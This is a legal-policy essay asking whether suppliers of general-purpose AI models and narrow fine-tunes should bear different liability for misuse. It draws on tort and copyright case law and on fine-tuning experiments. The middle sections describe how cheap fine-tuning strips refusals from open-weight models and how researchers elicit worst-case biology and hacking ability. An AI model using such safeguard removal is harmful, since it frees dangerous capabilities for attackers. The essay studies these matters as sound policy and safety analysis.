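# Should general-purpose AI models and narrow fine-tunes carry different liability for misuse?

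## The question and the parties it concerns

Liability for AI misuse concerns who must compensate the victim, or face punishment, when someone deliberately uses an AI model to commit a wrong. The wrongdoer is almost always liable. The law is much less settled on whether the people who built, modified or supplied the model are also liable. One proposal would treat suppliers of general-purpose models leniently, because those models have many lawful uses, and treat suppliers of versions tuned for one dangerous task strictly, because those versions have few.

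American courts are already considering cases about general-purpose models. In April 2025 a gunman at Florida State University killed two people and wounded six. PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* describes a suit in which a victim's family alleges that the accused, a student who has pleaded not guilty, asked ChatGPT when the student union was busiest. The family argues that OpenAI should have built ChatGPT to alert someone that the police might need to investigate. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI, responding to a suit over the shooting, says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. Florida also sued OpenAI in June 2026, accusing it of aiding and abetting mass shooters, among other things, according to NPR's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety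 lapses*. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators of both parties want the makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability when someone misuses the models.

People also use ChatGPT to write cover letters and understand tax forms. If the gunman had used a model that somebody had tuned to plan attacks on crowds, most people would think the case against its supplier far stronger than the case against OpenAI. The proposal would base a liability rule on that intuition.

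### From developer to victim

A model is a mathematical function that maps inputs to outputs, as Ramakrishnan explains in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The function consists of a vast quantity of numbers, called weights or parameters. These start out more or less random, and a training program, rather than a person, adjusts them. The program gives the model the opening words of a sentence, compares the model's guess at the next word with the real one, and changes the weights slightly so that the next guess will be closer. It repeats this over a large part of the text on the internet.

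Suppose a company does this, and then trains the result further until it can write software, summarise contracts and answer medical questions. The company is the original developer, and its product is a general-purpose model, an AI model that is trained on broad data and can do many unrelated tasks ("foundation model" means much the same). The European Union's AI Act has a similar test, which is that the model must be "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks" (quoted by Wang, Selbst and colleagues in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, 2026).

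Before release, the company adds safeguards against misuse. Some are in the weights themselves, as when the company trains the model to refuse requests for malware. Others surround the model, including filters on inputs and outputs, monitoring for suspicious patterns of use, and checks on who is opening an account. Which safeguards remain in place depends on how the company releases the model. If it keeps the weights on its own servers and lets customers send in queries, it can continue to monitor use and can cut a customer off. If it publishes the weights, anyone can download, run and modify the model, which is then called an open-weight model. The surrounding safeguards no longer apply when a user runs a private copy, and a user with modest technical skill can train the refusals out of the weights. Ramakrishnan describes publication as, in effect, an irreversible gift of all the model's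 capabilities to the world.

The company in this example publishes its model's weights. A small security firm downloads them and trains the model on several thousand examples of software flaws and code that exploits them. This is fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of data. The firm is the modifier, and it has made a narrow fine-tune, a general-purpose model fine-tuned for one task or field. Here the task is penetration testing, in which a client pays somebody to break into the client's own network and report the weak points. Instead of a whole new model, the firm can distribute an adapter, a small file of added weights (often a LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation) that changes the base model's behaviour and does nothing without it. The modifier may therefore have made only the adapter, while most of the capability comes from a base model that somebody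 else made.

The firm uploads its adapter to a host, a website that stores models for others to download. It could instead have used a fine-tuning service, which trains a customised version of a provider's model on a customer's data for a fee, usually without handing over the weights. The service's provider, often the model's original developer, has the customer's training data on its machines and can withdraw the finished model later. A host can take a file down but cannot delete copies that people have already downloaded.

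A user who has nothing to do with penetration testing downloads the adapter and the base model, breaks into a clinic's records and sells them. The user may be penniless, abroad or impossible to find, so the clinic and its patients look for someone else to sue further up the supply chain. Actual chains are often longer. Wang and colleagues also include data providers, suppliers of computing power and application developers, and they point out that the roles are often hard to tell apart.

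One party's fault does not by itself make the others liable. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer that gives a copy of its model's weights to a university, which carelessly fine-tunes the model into a diagnostic tool for rare diseases. The tool then gives a patient a wrong diagnosis. The university may well be liable, but Ramakrishnan finds it hard to believe that any court would also hold the developer liable, unless the developer had some reason to expect the university to be careless. This example involves an accident rather than misuse, but the question of the developer's liability also arises when the person downstream is a criminal.

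### Kinds of liability

Most of the claims at issue are torts, civil wrongs for which a victim can sue for compensation. The law professor Gabriel Weil, in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), gives a car accident and a punch in the face as examples. A person who throws a punch is directly liable, meaning liable for their own wrong. Secondary liability is liability for someone else's wrong, as when a knife seller helps a customer stab a third person. Negligence doesn't fit neatly into either category, because a seller who carelessly sells a knife to a violent man is liable for the seller's own carelessness even though the man inflicted the injury.

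Copyright complicates the division further. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation*, a 2023 study of the chain of firms behind generative AI, separates two forms of secondary liability. It ties contributory liability to knowledge of the infringement and vicarious liability to a financial interest in it. The Supreme Court returned to contributory liability in Cox v. Sony in 2026. But a model can also store passages from its training data. If a court regards the model itself as an infringing copy, then whoever distributes it has infringed directly, and *The Files are in the Computer* (2024) warns that the defence for products with lawful uses may then be unavailable. Fraud, hacking and violence don't raise this problem, because distributing a model's weights is not in itself any of those wrongs.

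Liability also varies with the supplier's state of mind, and at the far end it needs no particular state of mind at all.

A knife seller who urges a customer to stab a rival and supplies the knife acts with intent, because the seller wants the stabbing to happen. A locksmith who cuts a key for a man who has announced a burglary acts with knowledge, even if indifferent to whether the burglary succeeds. A locksmith who knows of no burglary but opens a flat for a stranger without asking for proof that the stranger lives there is negligent, because a careful locksmith would have asked. Under strict liability, a knife seller would have to pay for every wound from every knife sold, however careful the seller had been. That rule applies to people who blast with dynamite, not to knife sellers, and Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* proposes it for advanced AI.

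The difference between knowledge and negligence is important in the shooting cases. In Florida, OpenAI says it could not have known. In separate suits over a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, the plaintiffs allege that it knew enough to act. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports their claim that OpenAI's global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert the police about the alleged shooter. OpenAI denies this. If the plaintiffs prove it, their case will rest on what OpenAI knew rather than on what a more careful company would have noticed.

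According to Ramakrishnan, ordinary negligence is the only one of these kinds of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law. It requires reasonable care, which LawAI, a research institute for law and AI, describes as the care a reasonable person would take in similar circumstances. Courts apply this standard within limits. After a road accident, the Noema essay notes, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, not whether the driver needed so large a car or whether the trip was worth the risk. By analogy, a court might examine how carefully a developer tested and guarded a model without asking whether the developer should have trained it. Courts have also shielded ordinary sales from some negligence claims. Ramakrishnan cites rulings that car dealers have no duty to check whether their customers hold valid driving licences.

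### The proposal as an argument

Versions of the proposal have supporters. The computer scientist Andrew Ng argued in June 2024, in a post that Ramakrishnan quotes, that liability should attach to "specific implementations of technologies designed to meet particular customer needs" and not to the underlying base models. For copyright, *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) sketches a regime in which courts would treat generative AI as they treat Photoshop, with the user liable for infringing images and the toolmaker shielded from liability. It identifies systems designed specifically for infringement as the main difficulty with such a regime, and it leaves the publisher of a model fine-tuned to infringe well exposed to liability.

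Set out in steps, the reasoning is as follows.

1. General-purpose models and narrow fine-tunes differ in a way that courts can recognise.
2. A general-purpose model's many lawful uses make its supplier less blameworthy when somebody misuses it.
3. A narrow fine-tune's purpose makes its supplier more blameworthy when somebody misuses it.
4. Liability should follow blame, so the supplier of a narrow fine-tune should face stricter liability than the supplier of a general-purpose model.

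Premise 1 depends partly on engineering, covered in "What fine-tuning adds, removes and leaves unchanged", and partly on where the product begins and ends, covered in "What is being judged". Premise 2 faces challenges from the case law in "Capable of lawful use", which runs from the Betamax video recorder to Cox, and from negligence law in "Reasonable care". The tests of premise 3 are in "Intent", which starts with the file-sharing case Grokster, and in "Laws against tools made for wrongdoing". Premise 4 depends on who could have prevented the harm, covered in "Control after release", and on who counts as the maker, covered in "When a modifier becomes responsible for the model".

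Premise 2 needs a justification, even though it sounds the most obvious of the four. In *Moral and Legal Responsibility for General-Purpose Technologies* (2024), Grimmelmann and Widder ask why the existence of other uses should override the fact that some uses are harmful. A seller who hands a knife to a man announcing a murder is not excused because other customers use their knives to cook. Grimmelmann and Widder conclude that the appeal to generality is persuasive in some conditions but not others, and identify six factors that explain the difference.

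Foreseeability is one possible reason to treat the two differently. Wang and colleagues argue that the developer of a general-purpose model is far removed from the eventual harm and could not have predicted many of the uses. Telephone makers, similarly, are not liable for crimes that people organise by telephone. Ramakrishnan describes a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns enough to empty a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet, and finds it highly implausible that the developer should be liable simply for releasing a model that teaches well. But Ramakrishnan also thinks it indefensible, both as law and as policy, to hold that developers are never liable for foreseeable misuse.

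Premise 4 rests on the assumption that liability should follow blame. Defenders of strict liability deny this. On their view, the blaster pays for the neighbour's broken wall even after doing everything right, because the activity is dangerous and the blaster chose to carry it on. The word "supplier" in the premise also implies that each model has only one. In the clinic example, the original developer supplied a general-purpose model and the security firm supplied a narrow fine-tune of it. The proposal would therefore excuse the developer and expose the firm to liability, although the break-in needed the work of both.

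### What "narrow" can mean

Ramakrishnan uses "narrow" for a model that has few abilities. Engineers train such a model on data from one field, and a model that steers a car will not diagnose a disease. A narrow fine-tune is usually not narrow in this sense, because it starts from a general-purpose model and tends to keep much of what that model could do. Wang and colleagues accordingly still class a general-purpose model as general-purpose after someone has fine-tuned it for a single prediction task.

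"Narrow" can also mean that a model has few lawful uses. An example would be a fine-tune useful only for faking nude pictures of real people. This sense is closest to "tailored to infringement", the Supreme Court's phrase in Cox for a service with no substantial or commercially significant lawful use.

"Narrow" can also mean that somebody made the model for one purpose. This is a fact about the maker, and the evidence is what the maker designed, adapted or marketed the model to do. The university's diagnostic tool and the penetration-testing adapter are both narrow in this sense.

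A model is often narrow in one of these senses but not in another. A model trained from scratch to predict how poisonous a molecule is has only one ability, but every drug company has a lawful reason to want it. The penetration-testing adapter has one purpose and serves a lawful trade, but criminals who break into networks want the same skill. A fine-tune that only strips out a model's refusals may keep nearly all of the original's abilities and lawful uses, and it serves no single purpose. It is therefore not narrow in any of these senses, even though its maker has removed one of the main obstacles to misuse.

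This is a problem for the argument because its premises use different senses of "narrow". Under premise 1, abilities are the easiest thing for an engineer to measure. The excuse in premise 2 fails for narrow models only if they have few lawful uses, and premise 3 is about purpose. The argument fits a model well if it is narrow in all three senses. For any other model, the argument reaches its conclusion only by changing the meaning of "narrow" along the way.

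There are three views on how a model's generality should affect liability. One is that generality should reduce it. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher quoted by Willison (2024), argues that a model's creator can no more rule out harmful use than the developer of a web browser or a calculator can, and that liability would leave such tools to big companies with large legal teams. Another view is that generality should increase liability. Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) proposes a model bill that makes developers of the most powerful general-purpose models strictly liable for catastrophes, such as an event that kills 100 people, but excludes narrow, single-task tools. The third view is that generality should make no difference in itself. Wang and colleagues take a similar position: they want regulators to consider a system's use and consequences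 before its technical type, but would not exempt the firms at the top of the chain.

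## What fine-tuning adds, removes and leaves unchanged

Premise 1 of the proposal is that general-purpose models and narrow fine-tunes differ in a way that courts can recognise. Engineers can often establish that one model derives from another, but a court applying a liability rule would also need to know what the modifier changed and how much of the danger was already in the base model. Several experiments have measured this, and the results vary considerably with the kind of change and the kind of harm.

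### Four kinds of derivative

Some modifiers add a capability. The security firm in the clinic example did so if its training data taught the model to exploit flaws that the base model could not. Some remove safeguards, training out a model's refusals and leaving the rest alone. Some restrict a model to a field: a hospital might tune one to write discharge letters and want it to do nothing else. And some change only the instructions or the packaging. They write standing instructions for somebody else's model, perhaps connect it to a search engine, and sell the result under a new name without touching the weights. ("Intent" covers crime tools of this sort.)

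Someone who wants help with a weapon may use a single fine-tune both to add knowledge of biology and to strip out refusals. A hospital that fine-tunes a model may weaken its refusals without meaning to.

A derivative usually keeps most of its base model's abilities, and the mathematics of adapters helps to explain why. Each layer of a model multiplies its input by a large table of numbers, the weight matrix W. In the LoRA method, the modifier leaves W fixed and trains a small correction, ΔW = BA, so the adapted layer uses W + BA (Cheung, Dantam and colleagues, *Provenance Signatures for Low Rank Adaptations of Image Diffusion Models*, 2026). B has as many rows as W but only r columns, and A has as many columns as W but only r rows, where r (the rank) is far smaller than either dimension of W. In a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, W holds about 16.8 million numbers, whereas a correction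 of rank 16 holds about 131,000, less than 1% of that. The correction can mask what the base model learned, but it leaves W unchanged.

Modifiers can also adjust all of a model's weights. Heavy training on one subject may then damage the model's other abilities, but they tend to survive. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2023 conclusion by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning "rarely alters the underlying model capabilities". On this view, fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" around what the model could already do, and a little more training can revive an ability that seemed lost. The hospital's model can probably still write code and explain chemistry, although it was tuned for a narrow purpose.

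### Removing safeguards

Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that fine-tuning can undo a model's safeguards even when the person doing it doesn't intend to. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) likewise warn in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used datasets can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. Researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive further training, but O'Brien and colleagues note that attackers can consistently undo the existing ones within several hundred training steps or fewer, where each step is one small adjustment of the weights.

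Fine-tuning can remove most of a model's refusals at low cost. Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* describes an April 2026 study in which Yong and colleagues fine-tuned Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. About $500 of fine-tuning cut the model's refusals on a standard set of harmful requests from 100% to 5%. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's researchers also fine-tuned gpt-oss, the open-weight model that the company released in August 2025. Its refusals of unsafe requests fell close to 0%, and it kept its scores on general tests such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

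Someone who fine-tunes a model to remove its safeguards adds almost none of its knowledge. The base model had already learned whatever the altered model can explain, and the original developer paid for that training. But the modifier may have removed the only safeguard preventing a criminal from using that knowledge. Experiments cannot settle which of these should count for more in law.

In some fields, the original model had no refusals for fine-tuning to remove. The original gpt-oss never refused on OpenAI's hacking tests. When British and American government institutes tested Moonshot's later model, Kimi K3, its safeguards did not block requests to develop exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. A version of either model with the refusals trained out would therefore be little or no better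 at hacking than the original.

Wallace and colleagues observe that many open-weight models already have "uncensored" versions on public sites. Hadley, who founded Tech Against Terrorism, treats these versions as a terrorism problem in *Guardrails Under Test* (2026). Tse and colleagues point out that once somebody has made and shared a malicious version, users who could never have made it themselves can run it. On this view, one person pays the $500 once, and many others can use the result.

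Tse and colleagues note, however, that running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so they expect the risk from those models to be concentrated among well-resourced attackers. Given the $500 figure, this barrier seems lower for removing refusals than for other changes, though an attacker still has to pay for the machines that run the altered model.

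### Adding a capability

Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues wanted to know the worst that an attacker could do with the model. They tested the larger of its two versions, which has about 120 billion parameters. They assumed that the attacker had technical skill, good data and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. To simulate this attacker, they used OpenAI's most effective training methods to make the model as dangerous as they could, first in biology and then in hacking.

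For biology, the researchers removed the model's refusals, trained it on specialist questions and gave it practice in using a web browser. Its scores rose on many tests. On one set of written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, human experts scored about 20%. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, but the tuned model beat the experts. It still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even though the researchers had built a dataset to correct that weakness. On four further tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well on average as o3, a closed OpenAI model of the time.

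The researchers attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and adding a browser. The extra biology training helped less. The tuned model's danger therefore came mostly from knowledge and reasoning that gpt-oss already had, which the modification made accessible and supplemented with web access.

Fine-tuning gpt-oss for hacking improved it very little. The researchers trained the model on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions, in which players break into a program to find hidden text. On professional-level puzzles, the tuned model scored slightly higher than the original, but the difference was within the margin of error. On simulated computer networks, every model scored zero without hints. Other methods of improving the model gained no more than four percentage points. The researchers also estimated that the model would need 367 tries at each professional-level puzzle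 to solve 75% of them. An attacker might manage that many tries in private but would be unlikely to risk them against a live system. Most of the model's failures were unrelated to security, such as wasting time, mishandling tools and giving up on promising approaches too soon. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss heavily in these general skills, so training aimed at hacking had little left to improve.

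OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed this work and concluded that even the tuned versions did not reach "High" capability, which in biology means giving a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. That comparison concerns what the release added to the existing supply of open-weight models, and it doesn't show how much of a given attacker's ability would have come from gpt-oss.

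OpenAI was judging its own product and wanted to release it, so a reassuring result deserves some suspicion. The researchers say the true ceiling may be higher because their training sets were small, their software tools were simple, and they did not try putting back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out before training. Still, they had better methods and more skill than nearly any outside modifier. If they could barely improve the model's hacking, a hobbyist's "hacker" fine-tune of the same model probably didn't improve it much either. Saxe (2026) argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* that attackers can make open models more useful to them than closed ones by removing the safety tuning and adding dangerous abilities. For gpt-oss, removing the safety tuning helped in biology, but neither step did much for hacking.

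Further training can add a lot to what a model can do. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, as Kimi K3 with far more training, spread over hundreds of fields. In Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. A version of K3.1 Pro that Moonshot trained without any precautions solved 90.5%.

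*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) summarises Moonshot's explanation that the model's hacking skill rose steadily as the later stages of training grew. Moonshot traced the skill to security material in the general training data and to security tasks among the many others that the model practised on. Maier concludes that nobody deliberately trained the model to hack. That seems a little generous, since some of the tasks were about security, but hacking was clearly not the main aim.

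Taken with the OpenAI experiment, this result counts against the proposal. Training a model narrowly for hacking added almost no hacking ability, while broad training nearly tripled a model's score. K3.1 Pro was also made by further training an existing model, but it isn't narrow. A general-purpose model can also be dangerous without specialist fine-tuning. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that its model Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown flaws, in every major operating system and browser, and wrote working exploits for them without human guidance.

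Image models offer a better case for the proposal. Cheung and colleagues report that people use platforms such as Civitai to share and sell adapters trained on illicit content. Someone might, for example, train an adapter on photographs of a private person to fake sexual images of her. The base model can already generate a realistic human body, but it may never have been trained on images of her face, so the adapter provides her likeness. The modifier has then added something essential to the harm, and LoRA makes this possible with little data or computing power.

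### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

If most of the danger is in the base model, the original developer may be able to reduce it by controlling what the model learns. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, one on ordinary text and the others on text filtered to remove documents bearing on biological threats. Their stricter filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training. A gentler version used a second program to review the documents flagged in the final phase and restore those that looked safe. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used in training, and the filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects.

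The researchers then tried to put the missing knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens (words and parts of words) of text related to biological threats, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much retraining as models with the best existing safeguards. When a model has never learned the material, anyone who wants it in the model has to supply it. This makes the original developer's contribution much easier to separate from the modifier's than it was with gpt-oss.

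This is good evidence, but it comes from small-scale tests. Each attempt to restore the knowledge took about 17 hours on two processors, a tiny effort compared with that of the million-dollar attacker in OpenAI's study. The models were small and not meant to compete with the best of their size. The tests measured factual knowledge related to biological threats, not the ability to carry out an attack. They were also multiple-choice tests of a kind that can be gamed with simple shortcuts. Always picking the longest answer gives a score of 46% on the original set. O'Brien and colleagues removed many of the questions that could be guessed and added a format in which the model is not shown the alternative answers.

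Less thorough filtering of training data has had less effect. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of biology text in several of the datasets it used for gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose training data OpenAI had not cut in this way, and found no substantial difference in biology performance.

Moonshot's attempt with K3.1 Pro falls between these two. The company removed security-related data from two stages of training but kept the general programming tasks. The model's score on the in-house hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81.0%. This doubled the share of tasks it failed, but K3 had solved only 33.3%, so about five-sixths of the improvement since K3 remained. Moonshot's stated aim, quoted in AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), was only to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute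 frontier of cyber capability". By the company's own count, DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash scores 85.7% on the same test, so removing the data took K3.1 Pro from above an existing open-weight model to below it.

Filtering worked much better in biology, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to say firmly why. One likely reason is that the biology tests asked for specialised facts, which a model cannot state if it was never trained on them. Finding a flaw in a program, by contrast, draws on the same skills as writing and repairing one, and Moonshot wanted to keep those skills. Thinking Machines Lab, which publishes its own open-weight models, is hopeful about removing only those dangerous capabilities that depend on specialised knowledge, and regards even that as an open research question.

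An original developer can therefore sometimes make every later derivative less dangerous with only modest drawbacks, but in other cases doing so means giving up abilities that lawful users want. The "Reasonable care" section covers what this implies for negligence.

### Restricting a model and repackaging it

A modifier who restricts a model to one field could do harm by accident, though it seems the least worrying of the four because the hospital has a lawful purpose and no interest in anyone's weapons. O'Brien and colleagues took models in which a safeguard suppressed knowledge of biological threats and fine-tuned them on ordinary text unrelated to biology. The safeguard quickly stopped working, while models that had never learned the material did not change. If the hospital started from a model whose developer had only suppressed dangerous knowledge, the letter-writing version might be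 more dangerous than the original, and nobody at the hospital would have reason to notice.

Fine-tuning is also a poor way to restrict a model. It makes the model better at writing discharge letters but doesn't prevent it from doing other things. To limit the model to discharge letters, the hospital would have to add an external safeguard, such as a filter that rejects every other request. If the hospital published the weights, anyone who downloaded them could run the model without that safeguard.

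Repackaging leaves the weights unchanged but may still change a good deal in practice. The browser was one of the two main reasons OpenAI's biology model improved. A browser can also make up for knowledge that a developer has left out. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biological threats and gave their filtered models a passage containing each answer. The models did well, although they had never learned the subject. A firm that connected a filtered model to a search tool could therefore restore part of what the developer had withheld, without any fine-tuning. The researchers point out that somebody who can find the passage by searching can simply read it, so the model may add little.

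Other repackaging makes almost no difference. Extra software around gpt-oss barely improved its hacking, and browsing helped it make progress on a hacking puzzle only 4% of the time. A court could not tell from repackaging alone whether the seller had made the product more dangerous.

### Telling a derivative from its base

Suppose a website produces illegal images, and its operator says that it is only running a well-known open model. The complaint may belong with the original developer if that is true, but the developer would be wrongly blamed if the operator had secretly added an adapter trained on illegal material. Cheung and colleagues designed a test for this situation that doesn't require access to the website's weights. An investigator requests a batch of images from the website, generates another batch with the original model, and compares a statistical signature of the two.

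In trials with five adapters, the signature perfectly separated the original model from its adapted versions when the researchers ranked the results by score. With a fixed cut-off, it made a few mistakes and had an F1 score of 0.943 (F1 combines false alarms and misses, and the best possible score is 1). It was less reliable at deciding whether a model belonged to the original's family, with an F1 score of 0.800. The trials covered only image models, and the researchers assumed that the operator used the standard method and did not try to evade detection.

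A court may therefore be able to find out that somebody adapted a model, but the signature cannot show whether the adapter's maker wanted to produce illegal images or harmless ones, or how much more dangerous the adapted model is. To measure the added danger, an expert would have to run the base model and the derivative through the same tests, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and check whether the original refused, whether the derivative had extra tools and whether its skill had improved. When the base model has open weights, either side in a lawsuit can commission such a comparison. Some developers already do part of this work before release. Thinking Machines Lab, for example, fine-tuned its own Inkling models to bring out their worst-case abilities before deciding that it could publish the weights.

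## Capable of lawful use: the rule from Betamax to Cox

American courts have protected sellers of products with lawful uses for more than a century, first in patent cases and since 1984 also in copyright cases. That protection is the main legal support for premise 2 of the proposal, which holds that a general-purpose model's many lawful uses make its supplier less blameworthy when somebody misuses it. But the courts protected products for having lawful uses, not for being general-purpose, and their original reason had little to do with blame.

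### The patent rule

A patent gives its owner the exclusive right to make, use and sell an invention. Suppose a firm sells one part of a patented machine to customers who then build the whole machine without permission. The customers infringe the patent, and the firm has made their infringement possible, though it did not build the machine.

Congress dealt with such firms in the Patent Act of 1952, whose text Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, sets out. Section 271(b) of title 35 of the US Code makes anyone who "actively induces" infringement liable. Section 271(c) covers a seller who has encouraged nobody. That seller is liable only if all of the following are true:

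1. The item is a component of the patented invention, or a material or apparatus for carrying out a patented process.
2. The item is a material part of the invention.
3. The seller knows that the item is "especially made or especially adapted" for infringing the patent.
4. The item is not a staple article, meaning an ordinary article of commerce "suitable for substantial noninfringing use".

The last condition is the staple-article rule, which courts developed before Congress wrote it into the statute. Under this rule, selling a product capable of substantial lawful use does not by itself make the seller liable for buyers' wrongs. A hardware shop can sell screws to a customer who will use them in an infringing machine, but it may be liable under section 271(b) if it urges the customer to build the machine.

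### Betamax

Copyright law had no equivalent of section 271(c) when Universal City Studios and Walt Disney Productions sued Sony in 1976 over the Betamax, an early home video recorder that people were using to record the studios' television programmes. The studios wanted damages, a share of the profits, and a court order to stop Sony making and selling the machine. They sought nothing from the viewers. The U.S. Supreme Court decided the case in 1984 as *Sony Corp. v. Universal City Studios, Inc.*, which lawyers usually call the Betamax case.

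Most owners used the machine for "time-shifting", which meant recording a programme, watching it once at a more convenient time and then erasing it. In the studios' own survey, 75.4% of owners recorded for this purpose at least half the time. Many also kept libraries of tapes, and about a quarter fast-forwarded through the advertisements. Sony's instruction booklet warned that recording copyrighted programmes might be illegal, and the trial court found no evidence that the company's advertising had encouraged any of the copying described at trial.

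The studios relied on a case from 1911 about a silent film of the novel *Ben Hur*. The film's producer, Kalem, had no permission to adapt the book. It sold the film to dealers, who arranged for cinemas to show it. Kalem was liable for the showings, although it had not put them on itself. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the majority in the Betamax case, found the comparison weak. Kalem had made its film especially for public showings and had advertised them, whereas Sony sold a machine that could record any programme on television, including those whose owners did not object to recording.

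Sony won five to four. According to Ochoa, who draws on research by the law professor Jessica Litman, the justices had first voted five to four for the studios, and Sony won only because Justice Sandra Day O'Connor changed sides.

Stevens borrowed the staple-article rule from patent law but stated it three different ways in successive sentences. In the first, the seller of copying equipment is not liable if the product is "widely used for legitimate, unobjectionable purposes". In the second, the product "need merely be capable of substantial noninfringing uses". In the third, the question is whether the Betamax is "capable of commercially significant noninfringing uses". Ochoa points out that none of these matches the patent statute.

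The choice of wording could decide a case. A machine that went on sale yesterday is not yet widely used for anything, but it may be capable of a great deal. A machine that a few hobbyists use to copy films whose copyright has expired has a lawful use, though perhaps not a commercially significant one. The Court declined to say how much use would be commercially significant, because time-shifting was enough however the phrase was understood. Many copyright owners did not object to it. Representatives of the four big professional sports leagues and Fred Rogers, the presenter of a children's programme, testified that they had no objection. The majority held that time-shifting at home was fair use even when an owner did object. Fair use is copying that the law permits without the owner's consent.

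### Why the Court protected the seller

The majority worried mainly about control of the market. Universal and Disney together owned well under 10% of the programmes on television, and neither had a patent on the video recorder. If they had won, they could have kept the machine off the market or charged Sony a royalty on each one, and so set the terms on which the public could record the rest. Stevens explained that in patent law, holding a seller liable for supplying an article normally amounts to extending the patent owner's monopoly to that article. He wanted to leave other people free to trade in "substantially unrelated areas of commerce". The Court had made a similar point in a 1912 patent case, warning that liability for selling goods with both lawful and infringing uses "would block the wheels of commerce".

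Only part of this reasoning applies to AI misuse. A clinic that sues over stolen records has no monopoly to extend, and it wouldn't gain control over the sale of AI models by winning. But lawful users could still lose out. A developer that had to pay for every crime committed with its model might withdraw the model from people who use it for cover letters and tax forms. ("Reasonable care" discusses whether the rule suits physical harm at all.)

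A later justification for the rule is closer to blame. In Grokster, the 2005 file-sharing case covered in "Intent", the Supreme Court treated the Betamax rule as a limit on what judges may infer. A judge cannot conclude from a sale alone that the seller wanted buyers to break the law if the product has substantial lawful uses, but if it has none, the sale is good evidence that the seller did. On this account, premise 2 is roughly right, because lawful uses make a seller look less blameworthy by providing an innocent explanation for the sale. But one substantial lawful use can provide that explanation as well as many can.

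### Weighing the uses: Aimster

The Betamax opinion left it unclear whether a seller had to show that customers actually used the product lawfully. *In re Aimster Copyright Litigation* (Posner, 2003), decided by a federal appeals court in Chicago, held that the mere possibility of lawful use was not enough.

Aimster was free software that let people swap files through instant-messaging services such as AOL's. The company's server searched users' computers for a song and arranged its transfer without storing a copy. The software encrypted the transfers, so the company could not see what users were sending. Its tutorial used only copyrighted music as examples. Members of "Club Aimster" paid $4.95 a month to download any of the 40 most popular songs with one click, and their fees were the company's only income.

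The record companies argued that the Betamax rule applied only to products, and that a service provider is liable if it knows that customers are using its service to infringe. Posner disagreed. If knowledge were always enough, the record companies could have shut down AOL's messaging service, since some of its users were certainly sending each other copyrighted files. But Posner thought that courts should take into account that a service provider has a continuing relationship with its customers and may be able to monitor them and cut them off.

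Aimster argued that it was not liable because people could use its software lawfully. Posner rejected this too, because the argument would also protect a seller whose product people used only to infringe. He gave the example of a shopkeeper who sells slinky dresses and is not guilty of aiding prostitution, even if she knows that some of her customers are prostitutes. The owner of a massage parlour, however, is guilty if he knows that the staff sell only sex, even though they could give massages.

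Posner therefore required "some estimate of the respective magnitudes" of lawful and infringing uses. The opinion lists five ways people might have used Aimster lawfully, such as swapping songs by new bands that had waived their copyright or downloading a CD they owned but had left at home. Aimster had no evidence that anyone had ever used it in any of these ways.

Posner added that even a file-sharing service with real lawful uses would be liable for substantial infringement unless it could show that preventing or greatly reducing the infringement would have been "disproportionately costly". Aimster could not show this either. It had chosen to encrypt the transfers, and it gave no evidence that hiding them from itself had added much value or saved much money. The ruling upheld a preliminary injunction, which applies until trial, so Posner had to find only that the record companies would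 probably win.

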